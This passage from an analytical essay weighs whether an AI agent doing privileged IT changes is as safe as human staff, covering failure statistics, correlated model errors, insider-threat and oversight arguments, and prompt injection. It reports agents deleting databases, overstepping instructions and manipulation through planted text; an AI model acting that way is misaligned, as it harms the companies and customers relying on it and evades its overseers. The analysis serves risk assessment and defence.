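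A clean record also depends on how well the company looks for failures. If its checks would catch only half of the agent's serious failures, 6,000 changes with none detected put the upper bound on the serious failure rate at 0.1% instead of 0.05%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a medical trial reports no harm, how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for it.

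### The human rate is uncertain too

The staff's 10 serious failures are partly a matter of luck. A team with the same underlying reliability could have had 6 or 15, and the 95% interval for the true average runs from about 5 to 18 a year. To support a claim of parity, the agent would need 12,000 changes without a serious failure if the true average is 5, but only about 3,300 if it is 18.

Using the lowest plausible human rate would be too strict, because it combines bad luck on the agent's side with bad luck on the staff's. An exact test that treats both counts as uncertain requires about 7,000 clean changes instead of 6,000.

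This problem is much smaller for driverless cars. Waymo shows in a simulation that the uncertainty in its comparison hardly changes once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, and the real benchmarks cover billions. By contrast, when a company tests an agent, its staff may have made fewer changes than the agent has. Five years of records with 50 serious failures would narrow the estimate of the staff's failure rate to between 7 and 13 a year, but the oldest records would come from people working with different tools.

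### Why repeated runs count for less

The calculations so far assume that each change is independent. Suppose the 6,000 clean changes came from 60 test tasks that the agent attempted 100 times each. If it handles a task safely once, it will probably do so again, so the later attempts add little information.

Statisticians describe this with a within-task correlation *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0, two runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and if *ρ* is 1, all runs on a task end the same way. With *N* runs in total and *m* per task, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is roughly

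*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of runs is 6,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 195. The upper bound on the rate of serious failures is then 3/195, or about 1.5%, instead of the 0.05% that 6,000 independent runs would give. More runs on the same tasks would barely lower the bound, because 60 tasks can never provide more evidence than 60/0.3 = 200 independent runs. Running 600 tasks ten times each would raise the effective number to about 1,600 and lower the bound to 0.18%.

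At Incident-Arena's cost per attempt, 6,000 runs would cost between about $5,000 and $38,000, so the hard part is probably writing thousands of different tasks. A clean record also contains no serious failures from which to estimate their correlation, so the company has to assume a value or use the correlation between ordinary failures.

*Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of agents that have to follow company policies, made 90 paired comparisons, but they came from six variants of one experiment on the same 15 tasks. It therefore treats the tasks as the statistical unit and concludes that 15 is too few to show non-inferiority. Two variants of the same configuration moved the agent's score by 0.133 in opposite directions. Published figures from AI developers can be even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that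 one OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and that a 0% reported without a denominator may not mean there were no events.

Failures in real work also cluster, for example when several changes touch the same badly documented service. Pan and colleagues reanalysed how often safety drivers in California took over from self-driving cars, and found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this, they could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement over time from chance. No correction can account for a shared cause of failure that never occurs during the trial.

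### The driving precedent

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the think tank RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

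Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below people's, they would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, for an 80% chance of showing that it was lower at all. If it were 5% below, they would need 215 billion miles. The agent in the running example also has a serious failure rate 20% below people's. By the same formula, it would need to make about 250,000 changes, or two and a half years of work, for the same chance of showing that its rate was lower.

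Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that these cars were safe before their release. A decade later, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles nearly equal the distance in the first calculation. Waymo still doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. But its cars have had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58.

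This comparison was possible because serious injuries are more common than deaths and the difference is so large. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with an injury rate 20% below human drivers' would need to drive 161 million miles to show an improvement. In a test that allows two injuries, a fleet with a rate 80% below human drivers' would have an 87% chance of passing after about 8 million miles.

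A clean record over a short distance can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

Waymo collected these miles after its cars entered service, so they don't refute Kalra and Paddock's point about proving safety before release. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that adapt as evidence accumulates. A company can do something similar by first limiting its agent to changes that are easy to reverse.

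### Ways to need fewer trials

Counting events that happen more often reduces the number of trials needed. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to Kalra and Paddock, Bishop (2016) proposed comparing crashes instead of deaths, which he estimated would take only 1 million miles. He pointed out that driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal.

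The company could likewise compare the agent with its staff on all failures, which are 100 times as common as serious ones among staff. This assumes that no more than 1 in 100 of the agent's failures becomes serious. To confirm this by the rule of three, the company would need to observe 300 agent failures with none serious. At a 4% failure rate, that takes 7,500 changes, more than the 6,000 needed to test for serious failures directly. Counting all failures therefore saves trials only if there is separate evidence about how often they become serious. For example, the company could introduce 300 different faults into copies of its systems and check that rollbacks and backups contain each one. The faults would have to resemble the ones the agent makes.

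Pan and colleagues warn against pooling minor and severe events without an explicit severity model, meaning a formula for how often failures reach each level of harm. Suppose 64 of the agent's outages last over 10 minutes, and the number halves with every further 10 minutes. The company would expect two to last over an hour, even if it has not yet seen one. But this estimate is valid only if the worst outages are longer versions of the short ones. Deleting a database along with its backups is a different kind of event, and data on short outages are almost no help in estimating how often it happens.

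Prior knowledge can also replace some of the trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a Bayesian method, which combines earlier beliefs with test results, and applies it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. An assessor states only how confident they are that the system meets some ambitious target, and the method assumes the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that statement. Someone 90% confident that self-driving cars are 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million, but someone only 10% confident would need 476 million.

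For the company's agent, the same formula requires about 1,500 clean changes if the assessor starts with 90% confidence, and 10,400 if the assessor starts with 10%. The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For an agent, these might include a permission limit that blocks deletions, but probably not the language model itself. A strong prior also increases the evidence needed after a failure. After one death, an assessor who started with 90% confidence would need 3.9 billion miles of driving to support a claim that requires about 1.2 billion with a neutral prior.

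Stress tests reduce the number of trials needed the most. Suppose that 1% of the company's changes are dangerous enough to cause a serious failure, and the agent makes 60 different changes of this kind without one. Its failure rate is then at most 3/60, or 5%, on dangerous changes, and 0.05% on all changes. Reaching the same bound with ordinary changes would take 6,000 trials, a hundred times as many. However, the bound rises to 0.15% if dangerous changes are really 3% of the work, and the test misses any risk that a supposedly harmless change could also delete data.

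*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often failures occur. A fault-finding test can support an estimate only if the tester corrects for how often each case arises in real use. The number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. In a study of IBM software that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

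Another approach applies to harm that takes several steps, such as finding a credential, getting past a check and then deleting the backups. Testers can start the agent at each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where the agent has failed all ten tests of each step. They calculate how many attempts at single steps the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The limit is at least 169 if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The calculation assumes that each step is no easier in deployment than in the test, which the test can't show.

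### What carries over to a new version

Most companies will change their agent before they finish collecting evidence about it. Anthropic, for example, published its system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 three months apart. In three months, the agent in the running example makes about 25,000 changes. That is enough for any of the three tests of serious failures, but only a tenth of the 250,000 needed to show a 20% improvement.

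Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases to measure its overall effect on road safety. To decide whether a new release is safe enough, it relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument with its own tests. A company should be equally careful about using an old agent's record to approve a new one.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record reduces the testing a new version needs when an assessor is fairly sure that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has completed 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version's 69 million, because the assessor's strong initial belief in the old version's safety doesn't extend to the new one. In the company's case, where the old agent needed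 1,500 clean changes, the new one would need roughly 400 at 99% confidence and 3,700 at 80%, so a general impression that the new model seems better does very little to reduce the testing needed.

A reasonable rule is to keep the evidence that the update could not have affected and collect the rest again. The company can keep the human results and its evidence about safeguards that work independently of the agent, such as backups or a permission limit on the server. It should reset the count of clean changes to zero for every type of task on which the update could alter the agent's commands. A new model or system prompt affects every type. A new tool may affect only some, but the company should check this by repeating a sample of the other tasks.

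Failures should stay on the record longer than successes. If the old version once deleted the wrong database, the company should assume that the new one can do the same until it has passed several variations of that scenario. The company should also ask its supplier not to replace the model without notice. Zhao cites a study that found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently.

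Evaluators should compare each new version directly with the human baseline, not just with the previous version. If five successive versions each pass because their failure rate is within 1 percentage point of their predecessor's, the failure rate could rise from 5% to nearly 10%.

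## When equal failure rates carry different risks

A trial can show that an agent and the staff have serious failures equally often without showing how those failures are distributed over time. Ten failures in a year might happen separately or all in one afternoon. Operators with the same failure rate can also differ in how much damage each failure does, how fast it spreads, how soon anybody notices, how easily an outsider can deceive them, and how easily a manager can correct them.

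### Ten failures a year, spread out or all at once

The company's 40 operators average 10 serious failures a year in 20,000 changes. Suppose these failures are independent, and an agent takes over the same work. The agent averages 5 independent serious failures a year, but it also has a shared flaw, such as misreading what the backup command does. Each year, the flaw has a 10% chance of causing 50 serious failures at once. The agent's average is therefore 5 + 0.1 × 50, which is also 10.

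| | 40 operators | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average serious failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Serious failures in a typical year | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of 30 or more in a year | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of 6,000 changes without one | 5% | 22% |

In nine years out of ten, the agent looks twice as good as the staff, so the company would probably consider it a good purchase until the tenth year.

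Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. A trial of 6,000 changes covers 30% of a year's work, so it misses the flaw 97% of the time. The agent then has a 22% chance of a clean trial, the same as an agent that really is twice as safe as the staff. The trial should pass an agent no safer than the staff just 5% of the time, but that figure holds only if failures are independent.

At 20,000 changes a year, the company would need nearly 30 years to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw. Making the changes faster helps only if the changes themselves trigger the flaw. If the trigger is an expired certificate or an unusual date, the company has to wait for it or anticipate it. Even ten years of records could mislead. In that time, the flaw has a 35% chance of never triggering, which would leave the agent with about 50 serious failures against the staff's 100, and a 26% chance of triggering at least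 twice, which would bring the agent's total to 150 or more.

Whether 50 failures at once are worse than 50 spread over several years depends mostly on how quickly the company can recover. Suppose each serious failure takes down one service, and the company has two repair crews that each need four hours to restore a service. Over ten years, the staff's 100 failures cause 400 hours of outage, since they rarely overlap. The agent's 50 independent failures cause 200 hours. But when the flaw takes down 50 services together, the crews need 100 hours to restore them all, and the average service is down for 52 hours. That adds 2,600 hours, bringing the agent's total to 2,800, seven times the staff's downtime for the same number of failures.

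If a single rollback could restore all 50 services in four hours, the flaw would add only 200 hours and the two totals would be equal. A company that has practised restoring everything at once therefore has less reason to fear shared flaws than one that has only restored one database at a time.

### The beta-factor model

When several components fail because of one shared flaw or trigger, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate how often this happens. In this model, *β* is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. If each component fails at rate *q*, it fails on its own at rate (1 − *β*)*q*, and the whole group fails together at rate *βq*.

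The agent in the example fits this model if it runs as 50 copies, each averaging 0.2 serious failures a year, with a *β* of 0.5. Each copy then averages 0.1 independent failures a year, for a total of 5 across all copies, and all 50 fail together once every 10 years on average.

The model was built for redundant equipment, where even a small *β* makes total failure much more likely. Suppose two pumps each fail to start 1% of the time, and a plant needs only one of them. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. If *β* is 0.1, both fail about 0.11% of the time (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009²), or about 11 times as often. Adding a third or fourth pump would barely help, because the shared cause disables those too.

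PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. That is often too pessimistic. A flaw in how an agent handles time zones would affect only the copies whose work involves them. The alpha-factor model is more flexible because it estimates the share of failure events that hit exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. In the example, the agent averages 5.1 failure events a year, of which 0.1 are shared. Shared events are only 2% of all events but cause half of all failures, so a company that counts incidents rather than affected systems could easily dismiss them.

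Nuclear regulators have collected data on shared failures for decades. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, estimate that about 1.1% of failure events in pairs of motor-driven pumps disable both pumps. Recorded common-cause events in American nuclear plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, so the rate of shared failures in a technology can change. The decline also makes the remaining risk harder to estimate, because there are fewer events to learn from.

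Nobody has comparable data for agents on privileged tasks. A company can at least list what the copies of its agent share that could make them fail together: the model, the instructions, the credentials, the documentation they read and the time they receive updates.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share its flaws, but different models can also share flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

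The 33% is a rather low bar, since exam writers include tempting wrong answers and people fall for the same ones too. The trend with accuracy is more worrying. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, and also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, by the same formula that converts repeated runs on one task to an effective number of runs.

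In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The average model made about 325 errors, so roughly 16% of its errors were on questions that every model got wrong. That share can be read as a beta factor of 0.16 for a group drawn from seven families. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

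These results come from exam questions and judgements of text. The size of the correlation may well be different for commands on a live database, where an error message may correct one model but not another. But models that make the same mistakes on text are unlikely to have completely independent misconceptions about backup tools, because they learned about those tools from much the same manuals.

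Agents at different companies can also make the same errors. In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had ranked them randomly. Much of this may be sensible agreement about weak applicants, but the employers' decisions were correlated even though they had chosen their models separately. If thousands of companies run agents on a few similar models, a flaw could cause trouble at many of them on the same day, and they would all compete for the same outside help.

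### Using one model to check another

Companies often respond to unreliable agents by adding a second agent as a reviewer. Suppose 10% of the agent's 20,000 changes are faulty before review, and the reviewing agent misses 10% of faults. If its misses are independent of the first agent's errors, 200 of the 2,000 faulty changes get through. If half of the faults come from a misconception that both agents share, the reviewer misses all 1,000 of those and 10% of the rest, so 1,100 get through, or 55%. The nuclear handbook's formula gives the same miss rate for a human checker with high dependence on the operator.

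*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail together. In 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, one agent did the first part of the work and handed it to another. When both ran on the same small model, each failed in a little under 40% of tasks. Both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did, compared with about 23% if their failures had been independent.

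Part of the 90% probably comes from the handoff itself, since an agent that receives bad work is likely to produce bad work. Giving the second role to a different model reduced the association in all six comparisons, and choosing that model from a different vendor made no further difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one replacement from each vendor, and the replacements differed in ability as well as origin, so the result is weak evidence for purchasing decisions. Still, it casts some doubt on recommendations, such as Martin and Mercer's, that models from different vendors check each other's outputs, since those models may still make the same mistakes.

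Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but doesn't necessarily improve the decision. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the weaker judges added more errors.

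Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, reached a similar result with the beta-factor model. They had three models read web pages about nine chemicals and list each chemical's official hazard statements. On the chemicals with several statements, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, while the others failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once. Voting therefore protected against the worst model's errors but did not clearly beat the best model, and nine chemicals are too few to settle that comparison. The program that combines the answers can also fail. If it did so 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

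Model reviewers can also distort the parity test. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. If a company uses a language model to judge which of the agent's changes failed, the model will miss the errors it would have made itself, and the agent's measured failure rate will be too low. The measured human failure rate would probably fall less.

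Pan and colleagues suggest asking whether each stage of review adds independent evidence or just reprocesses the first agent's output. For the database migration that splits a name column, a reviewing agent's reading of the script is weaker evidence than the results of a program that counts the rows before and after and compares a thousand names. The agent's misconception can affect the program's results only if whoever wrote the program had it too.

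### Causes that people share

Assuming that the staff's failures are independent understates the risk they pose. All 40 may follow the same faulty procedure, several may be exhausted on the same release night, and team members can get into the habit of approving each other's changes without reading them.

Ma and colleagues count human error and bad procedures among the causes of common-cause failure. A technician who calibrates one pump wrongly will often make the same mistake on the next. For motor-driven pumps, they estimated that 1.9% of failures with a human cause disabled both pumps, compared with 1.1% of failures from all causes. For other equipment, the rate for human-caused failures ranged from about 90% below the overall rate to double it.

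Even a modest shared cause of failure changes the staff's chance of a very bad year. Suppose the staff have 8 independent serious failures a year, and once every five years a bad procedure causes ten more together. Their average is still 10, but the chance of 30 or more in a year rises from 1 in 4 million to about 1 in 20,000. The agent's chance is still far higher, at 1 in 10, but the exact figure for the staff is not very reliable.

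People seem to share fewer errors than models. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favours people somewhat, since the correct answer was whatever most human annotators had chosen. Human failures should also cluster less because forty operators reach the bad step in a procedure on different days, and after the first accident the others hear about it. One of them may also have been ignoring the procedure already because she didn't trust it.

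### Severity, speed and detection

Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They add that severity is often heavy-tailed for agents, meaning that most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic. In that case, a short record usually makes the average severity look too low. Suppose 99 out of 100 serious failures cost $100,000 each and the other costs $50 million, for an average of about $600,000. A company with ten serious failures a year has a 90% chance of seeing no $50 million failure in the first year. It would then estimate the average at $100,000, a sixth of the true figure.

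Human failures also have a heavy tail, partly because some people do harm deliberately. An administrator with a grudge can choose the most valuable database and destroy its backups first, whereas an accident affects whatever the operator was working on. Martin and Mercer consider human insiders most dangerous when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, directs them. A company that replaces 40 administrators with an agent may therefore replace one source of rare disasters with another, and neither shows up in a year of ordinary failures.

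Speed determines how far a mistake spreads before somebody stops it. Each operator makes about two of the company's 80 changes per working day, so if an operator misunderstands a command and nobody notices for two hours, at most one change is affected. An agent doing all the work would make 20 changes in that time. It would take about five hours to make 50 changes, the number of failures in the central calculation.

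A company can slow an agent down, for example by allowing only five production changes an hour or by requiring the first change of each kind to run for a day before the rest follow. This loses some of the time the agent saves. A person who has to wait after each step gets bored and looks for a way around the rule, but an agent doesn't have that reason to evade it. Speed also helps during an outage, when a correct repair in three minutes prevents harm that a tired engineer would need half an hour to stop.

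For quiet failures, such as an overly loose firewall rule, detection time matters as much as frequency. Suppose two operators each leave ten firewall openings a year. The first operator's openings are each found after an hour, which adds up to 10 hours of exposure. Nine of the second operator's are also found after an hour, but one goes unnoticed for 90 days, which brings the total to about 2,170 hours. A count of failures would rate the two operators as equal. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how long it takes to detect and contain failures, and what share of unsafe actions a safeguard blocks before they have any outside effect.

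An agent's commands are easier to log than a person's work, but an agent can produce more logs than any reviewer has time to read. Martin and Mercer suspect that a harmful AI system could be harder to catch than a human insider, because it works faster, may have learned from every published insider case, and behaves in ways that people find difficult to interpret.

An agent's failures can be easier or harder to recover from than a human operator's. The agent's log records the exact commands to reverse, which a tired engineer might not remember. But when one operator turns out to be unreliable, the other 39 carry on, whereas when the company discovers a flaw shared by every copy of the agent, it has to stop them all, and the 80 changes a day stop as well. If it has let most of its administrators go, it may have nobody who can make those changes or repair the damage.

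### The access of insiders and the numbers of outsiders

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* that AI operators combine the hard parts of two security problems, protecting a company from its users and protecting it from its employees. In his example, a social network has millions of users, any of whom might be hostile, so it relies on automatic limits that hold no matter what a user types. Its engineers need much broader access, which fixed limits can't make safe, so the company has colleagues review their code and requires two engineers to approve a sensitive command. This works because there are few engineers, and because one caught testing the defences can lose their job or go to prison.

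Shlegeris argues that AI agents doing engineering work inside AI companies will probably need the same broad access as engineers, but that there may be as many agents as users. In that case, he argues, human review can't keep up, and automatic limits would stop the agents from doing their jobs. He thinks security staff at these companies wrongly picture the agents as outsiders behind a locked-down interface. He also acknowledges that companies have many advantages over their AI systems.

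Several people who replied to him, some with a background in IT, dispute the point about access. Companies already divide their administrators' powers so that those who run the servers can't edit the logs of their own actions. They could divide agents' powers in the same way, with one agent writing a change, another reviewing it, and a third controlling access to sensitive data. One person guesses that agents could provide 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access. An agent can also ask for permission separately for every row of a table, which a human employee would find too tedious to tolerate.

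Companies will be tempted to give AI agents broad access because it is cheaper and more convenient, although they face the same temptation with people and many resist it. A more fundamental problem is that dividing powers works among people because they have different interests and blind spots. As one participant points out, an accountant and an electrician would find it hard to plan a fraud together, but much easier if they shared a brain. If the writer, the reviewer and the gatekeeper are copies of one model, the same flaw can make all three fail, even when the company has separated their permissions.

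It makes sense to treat an AI agent as an insider, despite another objection that it is only a tool, like a script. On this view, an administrator controls what the system does, and it won't plug in a USB stick it found out of curiosity. This is right about ordinary scripts, which repeat the same commands, but an agent chooses its commands, sometimes against its instructions. Shlegeris's argument depends on access and numbers, so it applies even if the agent has no intentions.

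For the company with 40 operators, how far the argument applies depends on the number of changes the agent makes. If fifty copies of the agent together make 80 changes a day, the company can still review them. At the 400 changes a day in the earlier example, it would have to rely more on automatic limits, and should give the agent only the access that such limits can make safe.

### Phishing and planted instructions

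Outsiders can also deceive a trustworthy operator into doing harm. They usually deceive people by phishing, which means sending messages that appear to come from a colleague or supplier. The equivalent for agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page, ticket or log that the agent reads during its work and treats as a command. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably distinguishes them.

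Failure rates for AI agents and human operators are hard to compare because published figures may be counts of messages, people or successful thefts. Ponemon's figure for credential theft, for example, doesn't show how many deceptive messages employees received, and thieves also get passwords in other ways. A fair comparison would measure how likely an attacker is to succeed against each with the same effort.

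Suppose, for illustration, that a phishing message deceives each operator 3% of the time and a planted instruction deceives the agent 0.5% of the time. An attacker who sends the message to all 40 operators has a 70% chance of deceiving at least one, and an attacker who can try 200 different planted texts has a 63% chance that at least one works. The agent's failure rate per attempt is one-sixth of the operators', but the number of attempts matters more here. People report suspicious messages, which usually limits how often an attacker can try, and the agent needs a comparable alarm.

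Manipulation also has different consequences for operators and agents. A successful phishing message deceives one or two of the 40 operators and gives the attacker their access. A planted text that works on one copy of the agent will probably work on most of the others that read it, so manipulation is itself a common cause of failure across copies. Pan and colleagues note that planted content can enter an agent's stored memory and influence its actions after the original text is gone. The company would then have to clean the agent's memory as well as restore the database.

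Attackers can't bribe an agent, threaten its family or exploit its debts, as they can with a human operator. A company can also apply the same check to every copy of an agent at once, such as refusing any command whose target isn't in the original ticket, which is more dependable than telling employees to be careful with email. To compare how easily staff and agents are tricked, a company could send harmless test messages to its staff and put harmless test instructions in the agent's tickets, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success.

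### Deterrence and correction

The threat of dismissal or prosecution keeps some people from misusing their access, and most would feel ashamed to harm colleagues even by accident. An agent has no job, savings or reputation to lose. Martin and Mercer think deterrence could still work on outsiders who might try to manipulate the agent. The company has to rely on prevention and correction to deal with the agent's own overreach.

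Some causes of human failure don't apply to an agent. It has no grievance against a manager, doesn't get tired during a long outage, and isn't tempted to sell customer data to pay off a loan. If a large share of the staff's serious failures happen at night, an agent with the same yearly average and a steady failure rate will fail more often than the staff during the day and less often at night. The company could then have fewer failures by using staff during the day and the agent at night than by using either for both shifts.

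Dismissal also works differently for agents. A participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's post compares a team of 100 developers with one of 100 identical agents. If one developer keeps releasing insecure code, the company can dismiss that person and lose 1% of the team. If one copy of the agent does the same, the others have the same tendency, so any remedy has to apply to all 100.

This is a drawback when the remedy is to stop using the agent, but an advantage when the company can fix the problem. If retraining cures 80% of the company's 40 operators of a bad habit, eight still have it, and new employees may bring it back. A corrected instruction or a new permission limit reaches every copy of the agent within minutes. But a mistaken correction reaches every copy just as quickly and would be a common cause of failure. The company can reduce that risk by updating a few copies first and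 waiting a day or two before updating the rest.

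## Whether human parity should decide deployment

Suppose the company with 40 operators sets its definitions in advance, runs enough trials and finds that its agent does no more harm per change than its staff. It still has to decide whether that justifies giving the agent access.

The argument that human parity should decide deployment has three premises. The company already accepts the risk that its staff pose. The risk from the agent would replace it instead of adding to it. And refusing an equally safe agent would give up faster, cheaper work and better night coverage without making anyone safer.

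People have debated the same argument about driverless cars for years. Engineers in that field call the condition *positive risk balance*, meaning that a computer driver is at least as safe as a human one. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the idea to a German ethics commission, which decided in 2017 that regulators should license automated driving only if it promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient, and most of their reasons also apply to privileged tasks.

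### Does the company accept its staff's risk?

Companies tolerate failures they would never approve of. Suppose 4 of the staff's 10 serious failures a year happen because somebody skipped a backup that the rules require. The company disciplines people for this and would prevent it if it knew how, so it has accepted only the other 6. An agent with 10 serious failures a year on the same work would match the risk the company tolerates, but would fail two thirds more often than the staff would if they all followed the rules.

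Average human driving also includes behaviour that nobody endorses. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) links 28% of road deaths to alcohol or drugs, 26% to speeding and 9% to distraction. A self-driving car can't be drunk, so if it has the same death rate as the average driver, it must be making fatal mistakes that sober drivers avoid. Likewise, an AI agent that doesn't get tired but only matches the staff's average is less reliable than the staff are when rested.

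The reply is that rejecting the agent doesn't make anyone follow the backup rule. An agent with eight serious failures a year would do worse than staff who followed the rule, but it would still prevent two failures a year. This is a good reply if the agent can't be improved soon. If a better version is three months away, waiting for it means half an extra serious failure on average. That may be worth accepting if the company suspects that nobody will fix the agent once it is in use.

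The company also accepts risk on behalf of customers, who may not bear it equally. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. An agent might similarly fail less often than staff overall, but mostly on small customers with unusual configurations. If staff failures are split evenly between large and small customers, an agent that fails just as often but only on small customers doubles their risk.

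Almost any new procedure shifts some risk between customers, so forbidding every increase in a customer's risk would block many improvements. It seems more sensible to forbid large increases for any identifiable group. The company can check for these by breaking down its failure counts by customer type.

### Does the agent replace that risk?

If an agent fails at the same rate as the staff but makes five times as many changes, it causes five times as many serious failures, 50 a year instead of 10. The extra changes may still be worthwhile. At the staff's failure rates and the costs assumed earlier, failures cost an average of about $600 per change, so an extra change of average risk must bring more than $600 in benefit after subtracting the cost of making it. The benefit is probably large enough for closing a serious security hole but not for tidying up a configuration file. Human parity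 doesn't distinguish between these changes because it compares only failure rates.

The agent may also leave much of the human risk in place. If it takes over every change but the 40 administrators keep their accounts in case it breaks down, any of them can still steal customer data, and the company has the agent's risk as well. The company could reduce the insider risk by keeping only, say, ten emergency accounts that set off an alarm whenever somebody uses one. Closing all the human accounts would remove that risk, but then nobody could step in when the agent failed.

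### Does refusing an equal agent gain nothing?

Refusing to deploy an agent can have benefits even when its yearly average matches the staff's, because the agent can still be far more likely to have a disastrous year. Deploying it may also weaken the company's ability to hold anyone responsible.

An engineer who destroys a customer's data through gross carelessness can lose her job, and her good record is at most a reason for leniency. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to judge a computer driver's conduct by the same standard as a person's and to hold the manufacturer responsible.

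Customers may receive much the same compensation whether a person or an agent loses their data. *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Rabanser et al., 2026), a Princeton University submission to the US government, cites a Canadian case that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements. If courts elsewhere agree, customers can claim against the company in either case. The company's own position is less certain, because its contract with the agent's supplier may leave it with the whole loss. It can settle this through contracts and insurance before deployment, and should include the price in the cost of using the agent.

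Koopman makes a different objection in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*. He expects people to ask after each dramatic crash whether a human driver would have done better, and to care much less about averages. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would do badly by this standard, since most engineers would have asked before using a token from an unrelated file.

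This is plausible as a forecast of public reaction, but using it as a rule for making decisions can increase harm, because a company that rejects an agent over three bizarre failures may go back to human operators who cause ten ordinary ones. Still, a failure that no competent person would have caused often points to a specific flaw. If the company knows about the flaw and can fix it cheaply, a low average failure rate doesn't justify leaving it in place. Koopman and Widen give the example of Tesla, which recalled cars that didn't come to a full stop at stop signs.

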